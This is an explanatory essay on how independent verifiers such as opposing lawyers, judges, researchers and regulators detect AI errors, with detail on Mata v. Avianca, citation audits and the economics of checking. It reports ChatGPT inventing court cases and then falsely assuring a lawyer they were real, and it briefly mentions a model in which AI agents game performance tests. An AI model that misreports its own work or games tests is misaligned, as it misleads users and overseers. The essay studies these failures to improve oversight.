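# How independent verification reveals failures in deployed AI systems

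## What it takes for an AI error to be found by an outsider

Chatbots sometimes make things up. Lawyers who drafted briefs with ChatGPT have cited court cases that never took place, and an airline's support chatbot has told a customer about a refund rule the airline did not have. In each example, the chatbot invented a plausible-sounding authority, but the invented court case is far more likely to become public. An opposing lawyer and a judge will read the brief and can look the case up, whereas only the customer reads the chat, and they asked because they did not know the rule.

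Such an error is generally called a hallucination, meaning content that an AI system invents and presents as fact. Some writers use the word more broadly. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary, applies it to a case in February 2025, when Google's AI Overview repeated an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. A reader could trace that falsehood to a human source, which a pure invention lacks. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* uses the narrower sense for scholarly papers, where a hallucinated citation credits a work that does not exist.

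Close reading rarely exposes fabricated information in an AI's output. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to studies that were never published. They note that such references often have correct formatting, real researchers' names and believable dates. To catch one, somebody has to check it against a reference record, which is a source outside the text that can be used to verify an output. Other reference records include case-law databases, recordings of conversations and companies' published policies.

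### Who counts as independent

Independent verification is the checking of a system's outputs by a party that neither made the system nor used it to produce those outputs, and that gains nothing if others accept them. The verifier may be a person, an organisation or a tool under their control. The tool may itself be an AI, provided the outputs are checked against a record outside it. Topaz and colleagues used a language model to filter out formatting slips, but classed a reference as fabricated only when it appeared in none of four outside catalogues. The verifier need not be neutral. An opposing lawyer who wants a citation to be false qualifies, because the only interest the definition rules out is an interest in the output's acceptance.

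The outsider cannot be the model itself. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fake citations notorious, the lawyers answered a challenge by submitting copies of the opinions they had cited. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that ChatGPT had written the copies too. Self-checking also failed in a more controlled setting. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) had 20 people with no training in data visualisation make charts with ChatGPT, and then judged 42 of the 178 charts to be unusable or close to it. ChatGPT identified none of the 42 as faulty. It offered an improvement as an optional extra in 30 cases and did not mention the problem in the other 12.

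A user reading over a draft is not an independent verifier either, because the user wants the draft to be good. Users can also do very little checking. In the same experiment, the researchers counted three attempts to verify the data across 60 sessions, and these consisted mostly of asking ChatGPT about its own methods, even though several participants had said they did not trust it. The participants were novices doing set tasks for a gift card. Professionals with a reputation to lose may well do better, although the *Mata* lawyers were professionals and also failed to check ChatGPT's output properly.

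Companies also check their own output, some of them seriously, but what they miss tends to come out only when an outsider checks. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, looked in hospitals' incident records for harm events that the office's own reviewers had identified among patients. Half were missing, often because the hospitals defined harm narrowly. That study did not involve AI, and the evidence for AI systems is weaker. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 publicly documented failures and found that in 19 of them no monitoring alert had gone off, and the problem was found through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. However, one person assigned the labels, and publicly documented failures are not a representative sample.

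Testing before release is different again, because real users have not yet brought their questions to the system. Even very careful testing misses faults. NASA reports that reviewers found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both.

NASA has a long-standing programme of independent verification and validation (IV&V). Its *IV&V Overview* follows the engineering body IEEE in naming three parameters of independence. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation does the checking and chooses what to examine and how. Financial independence means that the budget for the checking comes from outside the development organisation. Technical independence means that the checkers use their own expertise to assess the work.

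To check AI outputs, an expert needs both independent judgement and a source of truth that the producer does not control, because even independent judgement can rest entirely on figures from the system under review. Three senses of independence should therefore be kept apart: organisational, financial, and having one's own source of truth.

Suppose an airline hires a consultancy to review its support chatbot. The consultancy is a separate firm, so it is organisationally independent, but it is not financially independent because the airline pays it. The consultants score the chats against the chatbot team's own summary of the fare rules. If that summary contains a refund rule that does not exist, the consultants will pass every chat that repeats it.

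Something similar has happened with ordinary accounting software. The British Post Office ran a system called Horizon from 1999, and the false shortfalls it reported led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who managed local branches. According to Bajaj, auditors took the system's output as the truth. Paying them from another budget would not have fixed that.

### Five conditions

For an outsider to bring an error to light, five things have to come together:

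1. Someone outside the producing organisation sees the output.
2. A reference record exists for it.
3. The check is affordable, in money and in time.
4. The checker gains from finding an error.
5. A forum will act on the finding. A forum is a body that can receive a report of an error and attach consequences to it, such as a court, a regulator or a press council.

The court brief meets all five. The refund chat does worse, even though the airline's real policy is probably on its website, where anyone can read it for free. The only outsider who sees the chat is a customer who wants the generous answer to be true and has no reason to check it until the airline refuses to pay. The customer may then have a forum for the dispute. An Air Canada passenger took a chatbot's invented fare rule to a tribunal in British Columbia and won, but most people would not go to a tribunal over a fare.

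Evidence on what outsiders need to find AI errors is piecemeal, and some of the best comes from other fields. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Access to information and the prospect of a monetary reward each made people significantly more likely to expose a fraud. Reputation was generally a weak motive, except for journalists on big stories. The parallel with AI is loose, because fraudsters hide what they do, whereas a chatbot's operator may not know that anything is wrong. Still, the findings suggest that access to a system's output and a reward for checking it each help outsiders find errors.

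Sometimes even the producer doesn't know about a failure. Many cars with driver-assistance systems record little about a crash or cannot transmit what they record, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, warns that a manufacturer may not know of a crash unless the owner contacts it.

Reference records differ in which errors they can expose. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free tool that takes a legal citation and finds the case. Its version for developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million on file, which makes a fake case very easy to expose. But Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool only shows that a case exists, and a person still has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument. Lawyers have mostly relied on paid services to find out whether a later court has overturned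 a case. If an AI system leaves a strong argument out of a brief, no database will reveal the omission, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

The AI errors that outsiders expose tend to be the ones that are easiest to prove. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made this complaint about the biomedical audit. Hosseini called wholly invented references the "low-hanging fruit" and saw a bigger problem in inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations to real papers, which nobody can yet detect reliably.

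Errors can also go uncorrected when the forum is slow, as in biomedical publishing. Anyone can search the catalogues, and thousands of readers see the papers. Yet when Topaz and colleagues ran their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers with fabricated references. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news outlet. Some readers may have noticed a missing study and kept quiet, or written to a journal and received no reply.

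Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, but Topaz would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the fake references. In the audit, 91% of the papers had only one or two.

### Known errors and actual errors

The detection rate is the share of actual errors that somebody finds and reports. It can fall lower than people expect because several moderate losses multiply.

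Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 3% of them are wrong, which makes 300 errors. Outsiders check 5% of the outputs, chosen without regard to quality, and so come across 15 of the errors. They recognise 80% of those, or 12, and report half of the ones they recognise. Six of the 300 errors become known, a detection rate of 2%.

Now keep the system exactly as it is and change the people around it. Outsiders check 60% of the outputs, recognise 90% of the errors they meet and report 80% of those. The 300 errors shrink to 180, then 162, then about 130. The detection rate is now 43%. In general:

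known errors = outputs × error rate × share checked × share recognised × share reported

The last three terms multiplied together are the detection rate, and they describe the checkers, not the system.

This can make the more accurate system look worse. Suppose only 1% of outputs in the closely checked field are wrong. About 43 of its 100 errors become known, compared with 6 of the 300 errors in the thinly checked field. Anyone who compared only the known errors would conclude that the more accurate system was about seven times worse. For the thinly checked field to reach the 130 known errors of the earlier example, about 6,500 of its 10,000 outputs would have to be wrong.

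Real checking is more complicated than the formula. People look harder at outputs that seem odd, which raises the detection rate for clumsy errors but barely changes it for well-formed fakes. Checkers also raise false alarms, which the formula leaves out. Neither complication makes it valid to rank fields by error rate using only counts of known failures. That would also require knowing how many outputs there were and what share of the errors were found, and for most uses of AI nobody knows either.

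Courts have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to the count in Charlotin's database that Hicks cites. Charlotin describes the universe of fake citations as "necessarily wider" than this. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, places 64% of the entries in a category made up mainly of people without a lawyer and 18% in one for lawyers and law firms. Lee warns that the figures "do not establish comparative rates of error", so they do not show that lawyers are more careful. The list also includes suspected and disputed cases.

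Regulators with far larger databases give the same warning. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm from medical devices, and it says in the notes to its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* database that the reports alone cannot be used to establish how often a problem occurs, follow a trend or compare devices. When NHTSA first released crash reports for automated vehicles in 2022, it cautioned that the totals did not account for how many vehicles each company had on the road or how far they had driven.

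To measure an error rate, an outsider must instead apply the same test to every output in a defined set, or to a random sample of them. Topaz and colleagues came close to this when they checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Because the same procedure covered every year, increased checking cannot explain the rise.

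The level of fake references is less certain than the trend. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and found the procedure right in 91% of cases, but their check could not show how many fakes the procedure had missed. The audit also left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, mostly websites, books and reports. Some of the fakes may have nothing to do with AI, since paper mills (businesses that sell bogus research papers) also make up references.

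## Who has the means and the motive to check

Ten kinds of people and organisations might catch an AI system's error. The comparison includes the developer, the organisation that uses the system and the individual user because they usually see the output first, although they are not independent.

| Possible verifier | What it can see | What it can check against | What it gains | What would keep it silent |
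|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test results, and user chats where contracts and privacy rules allow | Test answers, but rarely its customers' files | A better product, fewer complaints | Bad publicity, lawsuits |
| Organisation using the system | Every output, if it keeps logs | Its own policies and files | Less liability, fewer lost customers | The cost of review, and having to admit fault |
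| Individual user | Only their own outputs | The web, linked sources, what they already know | Avoiding a bad decision | No suspicion, embarrassment, or liking the answer |
| Opponent in a dispute | Whatever the other side submits | Public databases, their own documents | A stronger case, sometimes money | The error helps them, or they made a similar one |
| Person misquoted or misdescribed | The published text, if they come across it | Memory, emails, recordings | A correction, a repaired reputation | Fear of spreading the false claim further |
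| Competitor | A rival's public product | Its own data and expertise | Customers | Its own product may have the same fault |
| Researcher | Public outputs, and sometimes company data | Catalogues, or an answer key they build | Publications | Loss of access, little credit for routine checks |
| Journalist | Published outputs, leaks, tips | Documents, interviews, public records | A story | The error is too small to be news, or a libel suit looks likely |
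| Insurer | Claims, and what clients disclose | Loss records from many clients | Fewer payouts, better pricing | Confidentiality, and it can simply raise the premium |
| Regulator | Mandatory reports, and whatever the law lets it demand | Legal standards, inspections | Success in its mandate | Too few staff, narrow powers |

Few parties have both good access to an AI system's output and a strong motive to check it. An airline can read all of its support bot's chats and compare them with its refund policy, but it has little incentive to search thoroughly because it would mostly find customers it owes money. An opponent in a lawsuit has a strong motive to find errors in what the other side's AI wrote, but sees very little of it.

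There seems to be no count of who exposes AI errors across all these groups, but there is one for corporate fraud. Among 216 alleged frauds, Dyck and colleagues credit employees with exposing 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission only 7%. When they weight the cases by the size of fines and settlements, the media's share rises to 24%, because journalists mostly go after big frauds. Employees do well because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, so finding it takes almost no extra effort.

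People who expose fraud can suffer serious consequences. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client, which is a predictable risk when the company being audited pays the auditor. Journalists who broke a fraud story, however, were more likely than comparable colleagues to move on to a better job.

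### When a check is worth the trouble

A person who considers only their own interests should check an output when

q × d × B > c

Here q is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the checker would recognise the error, B is the checker's gain from finding it, and c is the cost of the check.

In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) derives nearly the same rule for people reading research papers. If an author's papers are correct with probability ρ and using a wrong result does damage D, a reader who trusts a paper without checking can expect to lose (1 − ρ) × D. A perfect check removes that loss, so it is worthwhile whenever the loss exceeds the cost of checking. Kuhle also considers an imperfect check, which catches an error with probability η and so removes only that share of the loss. The condition then becomes (1 − ρ) × η × D > cost, which is the rule above with different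 symbols.

A litigant who has just received the other side's brief might think there is a 5% chance that it cites an invented case. If it does, looking up the citations would expose the fake nine times out of ten. Exposing it would be worth $20,000, through a stronger position and perhaps a court order making the other side pay costs. The expected gain from checking is 5% × 0.9 × $20,000 = $900, and the check costs $200. Checking would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a fake was above about 1.1%.

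Suppose a chatbot has promised a customer a $100 refund. The chance of an error is again 5%, but the customer has only a 50% chance of recognising it, because fare rules are hard to read. The expected gain from an hour of checking is therefore 5% × 0.5 × $100 = $2.50. If the customer values an hour at $15, the refund would have to be at least $600 to justify checking. Even a customer who was certain to recognise the error would gain only $5 from checking the $100 refund.

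If the airline's refusal to pay leads the customer to put the chance of a chatbot error at 60%, the same hour of checking is worth $30, twice what it costs.

In surveys, people say they roughly follow this rule. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what a chatbot told them, and 51% said they did so selectively. One participant reported being more likely to check "the greater the impact of an incorrect answer" and the less they could judge the answer from their own knowledge. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. In experiments described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), people also engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient.

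People's recorded behavior fits the rule less well. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong, and tracked the websites they visited. Of the 199, 82 consulted sources other than AI on all six questions and 63 did so on none. Whether an answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it, but those who trusted chatbots more checked less.

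A correct answer earned 10 pence. Even someone who knew that half the answers were wrong could expect to gain only 5 pence from a perfect check, which is what the study paid for about 14 seconds at £12.50 an hour. Someone who cared only about money would have checked almost nothing, yet the largest group checked everything. Perhaps they felt they owed the researchers some effort, or were just in the habit of checking. Visits to ordinary websites did not predict better answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen wrong answers that were common in search results, so d was low.

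People seldom use the links in an AI answer to check it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with the chatbot whose references drew the most attention, the students clicked only about 12% of the time. Ordinary searchers, who haven't been asked to judge accuracy, click even less. According to Pew data in PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*, only 1% of visits to a page with an AI summary led to a click on a link inside the summary.

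Telling people which answers are doubtful does help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw one kind of uncertainty signal searched the web to check about 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. Participants who saw no signal did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. In the rule's terms, the signal gave people a separate q for each answer, and they checked more often where q was high.

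### Why too few people check

In the rule, B covers only the checker's own gain. Suppose n people rely on the same output and exposing an error would save each of them b. The check is worth making for the group when q × d × n × b > c, but each person acting alone compares only q × d × b with c. If c lies between those two amounts, nobody makes the check, even though the group would gain from it.

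Suppose a chatbot misstates an airline's baggage rule to 2,000 passengers a year, and each overpays by $20. Together they lose $40,000, far more than the $300 worth of somebody's time it would take to prove the error and get the airline to fix it. But no passenger will spend $300 to save $20, and each would be better off if another passenger did the work, which economists call the free-rider problem.

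An opponent in a lawsuit has a motive to check because they collect most of the gain. Rewards can create a similar motive. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such rewards are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays a large part of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries.

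In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the free-rider argument for AI in general. They call verification a "global public good" that markets undersupply, because a firm that deploys unchecked AI agents keeps the profit while the risk falls on everyone. In their model, a firm spends on verification until another dollar would reduce its expected liability by only a dollar. If nobody can hold the firm liable, it spends the lowest feasible amount.

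*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a model in which extra verification alone does not necessarily leave people better off. In the model, firms use AI agents that may divert computing power from useful work to something else, such as gaming a performance test. The firms can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive, but when all of them do so, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off. The verification in this model restrains an agent's behaviour instead of testing a finished output, so the result applies only loosely to court briefs and refund chats.

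AI can make the shortage worse by making papers easier to write. Readers in Kuhle's model have a fixed amount of attention, and the burden of checking a paper grows as more papers compete for it. If a correct result is worth 1 to the reader, a wrong one does damage of 2, and the burden of a check is 0.2, readers verify papers by authors who are right between 20% and 90% of the time. They ignore authors below that range and trust those above it. When the burden rises to 0.5, they verify only between 50% and 75%. At two-thirds they verify nothing and go by reputation alone, so errors by respected authors pass unchecked. Kuhle notes that the opposite would happen if AI reduced the burden of checking faster than the effort of writing.

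Even when people check, they often repeat one another's work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes a shared record that ties each check to a specific claim in a specific version of a paper and directs people to uncertain, important and neglected work. This would save later readers a lot of effort, but somebody would still have to make the first check, and people would be even more tempted to wait for someone else to do it.

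### Why workers check less than their employers want

Inside an organisation, the employee who gave a task to an AI is often the person best placed to catch an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how perfectly rational employees can check too little.

In the model, a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and how much effort to put into checking the AI's answer. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. When the worker catches an error, they redo the task by hand. The worker weighs their own stake in the outcome against their effort. The institution usually has a larger stake and bears only part of the burden of that effort.

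With the paper's illustrative numbers, a worker can gain by delegating to the AI without checking while the institution loses. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts only 30% of the worker's effort as its own loss. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 2.5 points of effort. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 points from that but saves 2.5 in effort, for a net gain of 1.1. The institution loses 2.6 and saves 0.75, for a net loss of 1.85.

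A worker may have no reason to check the AI's answer even when the institution would benefit from the check. Suppose a thorough check takes the worker 1 point of effort (c) and catches one AI error in six (d). The AI is wrong 35% of the time (q), and redoing a failed task is worth 8 points to the worker after the extra effort (B). The check is then worth 0.35 × 1/6 × 8, or about 0.47 points, which is less than the effort it takes, so the worker skips it. The same rule, q × d × B > c, favors checking for the institution, because its B is larger and its c is smaller. The check is worth about 1.09 points to the institution and takes 0.3.

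A better AI can even make the results worse. For example, a faster worker might need only 1 point of effort to do the task by hand and barely be able to spot AI errors. If the AI is right 65% of the time, this worker would lose 1.4 points by delegating and save only 1 point of effort, so they do the task themselves. If the AI improves to 70%, they would lose only 0.7 points, so they delegate. The institution then gets 70% of these tasks done correctly, down from 75%. Because the worker in the basic model delegates either everything or nothing, a small change in ability can abruptly change their behaviour.

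Huang and colleagues then let the institution reward checking that it can observe. With a reward of 0.2 points per unit of effort, more workers check what they delegate, and AI lowers quality for fewer of them. The worker who catches one error in six still does not check, but a slightly better checker, who would catch 23% with full effort, starts to check a little. In the model, effort always improves the odds of catching an error, but real employees might learn to produce evidence of checking, such as ticked boxes, without looking very hard.

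The paper shows how to fit the model to data, using a set of chest X-ray readings, but does not test the model against behaviour. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of 38 cases. With an AI's help, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. This looks like the trade-off the model describes, but the data come from one clinician and few cases.

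### What it costs an organisation to check

An employer that does want its staff to check has to pay for their time. In *The Checking Problem*, the independent researcher Ahuja (2026) measured how much checking AI tools need in the kind of document work that regulated financial firms do. The six tasks included pulling fees and dates out of fund documents, screening names against a list, and reconciling account balances. Ahuja gave them to four AI models in three set-ups. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence in each item. In the third, it then reread and corrected its own work. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up three times.

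A combination passed the demonstration bar if it got everything right once, on one case. To pass the production bar it needed four properties:

- **Accuracy:** at least 99% of items are correct across all cases and repeats.
- **Reproducibility:** the same input gives the same output every time.
- **Groundedness:** at least 95% of the passages that the tool cites really occur in the source.
- **Detectability:** the tool's confidence separates right items from wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right item has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ahuja required 70%, where 50% is no better than a coin toss.

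Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration bar and 32 passed the production bar. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration bar, 22 failed on accuracy, 15 on detectability, 8 on reproducibility and 6 on groundedness. Many failed on several of these.

Ahuja then estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. A reviewer can start with the least confident items and stop at a threshold set on earlier cases. The plain set-up gave no confidence scores, so the reviewer had to read 100%. Citations and confidence scores cut this to 49%. Adding the self-check cut it only to 44%, and that set-up took 2.3 times as long as the plain one. It was also slightly less dependable, with errors staying within the limit in 16 of 20 combinations, compared with 17 without the self-check.

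Ahuja concludes from this that the cost of checking may limit the use of AI more than how often it makes errors. If a tool extracts a management fee from a long document, a person can confirm it quickly, so the tool saves money even if somebody reviews every item. Checking an answer that calls for judgement can take nearly as long as working it out, so the tool saves very little however often it is right.

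The reasoning is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Accuracy was a factor in 22 of the 25 failures, so Ahuja states the argument conditionally and does not deny that accuracy may be the main constraint. The study measured the share of items to review, not hours or money, and it did not observe any firm deciding whether to deploy a tool. A firm might also need only spot checks where a plain tool almost never errs, and in Ahuja's tests every set-up extracted the fields perfectly.

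Catalini and colleagues expect that when checking is expensive, firms under pressure to automate will deploy the system unchecked rather than hold back. The two accounts may suit different firms. A bank that has to answer to a regulator for each error cannot easily skip the review, so expensive checking may stop the project. A company whose customers bear the losses can more easily deploy without one.

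### Whether motive is enough

Even if the right reward gets people to check, motive alone may not be enough for outside verification, because people with something to gain can exaggerate. A litigant may call a mistyped page number a fabrication, and a competitor may present one bad answer as typical of a rival's product.

Evidence from fraud cases is mixed. In an earlier version of their study, Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing frauds against the government aided detection without increasing frivolous suits. But to build their sample, they had to screen out many shareholder lawsuits against large US companies. They began the last stages with 501 and discarded more than half, mainly suits that courts had dismissed, suits that settled for under $3 million and certain types of case that did not fit the study. Some of those suits may have had merit, but the researchers evidently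 did not consider a lawyer's decision to sue good evidence of fraud.

People with a stake in the outcome also check only what might help them. Someone misquoted in an article will complain if the invented words make them look foolish, but may say nothing if the words make them sound wise. A customer will dispute a chatbot's mistake that costs them $100, but not one that gains them $100. Even if every complaint is true, the complaints together can therefore give a badly skewed picture of a system's errors.

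A public reference record largely prevents people who report errors from exaggerating them. Litigants look for errors out of self-interest, but when one alleges that a case does not exist, the judge can search the same database to see whether that is true. Researchers can make their own claims checkable in the same way. Ahuja published the code and gave the official filing number of each real document in the study, so readers can retrieve the documents and rerun the scoring.

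Reference records can be wrong too. One of Ahuja's answer keys put a client in the wrong regulatory category. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while another looked perfect because its answer matched the error in the key. All the automated checks passed, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that looked implausible. If the record is public, many more people could notice such an error.

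A public record does much less to prevent selective checking, because someone still has to want to look. Opposing interests can provide that motive. In a lawsuit, each side reads the other's brief, so someone is looking for errors in either direction. But if an airline's chatbot wrongly tells customers that they are not entitled to a refund, they have no particular reason to doubt the answer, even if the correct policy is on the airline's website, and the airline saves money every time they believe it.

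## How opponents and judges find invented citations

A lawyer who wants a judge to accept a point of law usually has to cite an earlier court decision that accepted it. The citation gives the place where that decision is printed. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints the decisions of the US federal appeals courts. Anyone can turn to that page and check whether the case there is the one the lawyer named.

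Looking up a citation usually takes minutes, but it isn't always free. Westlaw and Lexis, the two big American legal databases, charge for access. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that commercial providers can bill up to $100 for a single query, and that free collections have gaps. In their test material, 132 genuine citations returned nothing from CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free database. An empty search is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that a citation is fake. Searching is easier in Canada, where the non-profit CanLII gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts. A tribunal in Ontario reasoned that anyone worried about an AI's citations needed only "a simple search on CanLII".

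Opposing lawyers do much of the checking as a normal part of their job. They have to look up and read a cited case before they can argue that it does not apply, so discovering that it does not exist takes almost no extra work.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also makes whoever signs or files a paper responsible for it. That person certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. The rule applies even to people without a lawyer, and filers can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Some courts now state the duty explicitly. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

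If a judge rules on a fake citation, the ruling usually becomes public and often goes into the same databases used to expose the fake, where other people can find and count it.

### From filing to sanction in *Mata v. Avianca*

Typically, the opponent objects to a filing, or a judge or law clerk searches for a case it cites and cannot find it. The judge then orders the person who submitted the filing to explain, holds a hearing, decides on a sanction and publishes the decision. *Mata v. Avianca* went through all of these steps in under four months, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, described them in detail.

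Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that limit. His firm's research subscription covered few federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) recounts that ChatGPT first gave him a general argument without any cases. Schwartz then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT responded with cases it had made up.

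Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later. They said they had been "unable to locate most of the case law" in the brief, and listed seven decisions they could not find. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither of them withdrew the brief.

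The court then ran its own search and could not find several of the cases either. On 11 and 12 April, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions and warned that he would otherwise dismiss the lawsuit. Proving that a decision does not exist is hard, but a lawyer who has cited a real one can easily produce it. LoDuca filed copies or excerpts of all but one. The lawyers later admitted that ChatGPT had generated six of the decisions.

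Castel compared the copies with the record. The supposed decision in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was cited as 925 F.3d 1339, which is the citation for *J.D. v. Azar*, a real case from a different appeals court. Its docket number belonged to yet another case. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. The text was also inconsistent, beginning as a claim over a man's death and turning into a complaint about an overbooked flight.

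On 4 May, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished, and he later extended the order to Schwartz and their firm. On 25 May, Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT. Both lawyers testified on 8 June, and two weeks later Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on them and the firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

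Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply. A lawyer can also violate Rule 11 by continuing to press an argument after learning that it has no merit. An opponent's objection therefore reveals the error and also puts the lawyer on notice, and standing by the citation after that is itself misconduct.

Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT, which had invented the cases, whether *Varghese* was real and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In his affidavit of 25 May, Schwartz suggested that he had asked before relying on the cases in court. In June he declared that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer would be false. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

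Schwartz's one proper check was to look up *Varghese* himself, and he found nothing. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. He supposed that the decision might be unpublished or hard to get. Avianca's lawyers also found nothing, but they correctly concluded that the case didn't exist, probably because they had good reason to want that to be true.

Castel attached the text of *Varghese*, one of the fake cases, to his ruling as an example. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text into their databases, with links to other invented cases. Within a few days, both companies replaced the text with an image. They now put a warning on rulings that discuss invented citations.

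The rules for sanctions depend on who raises the problem. An opponent who seeks sanctions under Rule 11 must give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. If the other side does neither, the judge can punish an argument that was objectively unreasonable. In New York's federal courts, a judge who acts without such a request must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith. Castel had acted on his own initiative, so the lawyers' false statements mattered a great deal as evidence of bad faith.

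Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, proposes dropping both the 21-day grace period for invented authorities and the bad-faith requirement for cases that judges start themselves. The grace period can also lower the count of known errors, because a lawyer who withdraws a brief in time may avoid any ruling, leaving researchers nothing to find.

### What the Charlotin database counts

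Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects court rulings on invented citations from around the world. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites the latest exact count of 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court makes more than a passing reference to the use of AI and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that a party had used AI, and calls this a judgment call.

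A single entry can therefore cover several fake cases, and it does not always involve a punishment. *Mata* is one entry, but Charlotin lists ten fabricated cases in it. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, it found 116 marked as leading to a professional sanction and 158 with a monetary figure above one dollar. Other entries record only a warning or an order to explain.

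The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had grown to 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, gaining about five entries a day in both periods. Courts may have been catching fakes at a steady rate, or five a day may be about as many as Charlotin can process. In December, when he was adding five or six a day, he told Bloomberg Law that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

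He also adds older decisions as he finds them. The October figure includes 939 matters from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held in the last days of 2025. So the total for 2026 will probably also keep rising after the year ends.

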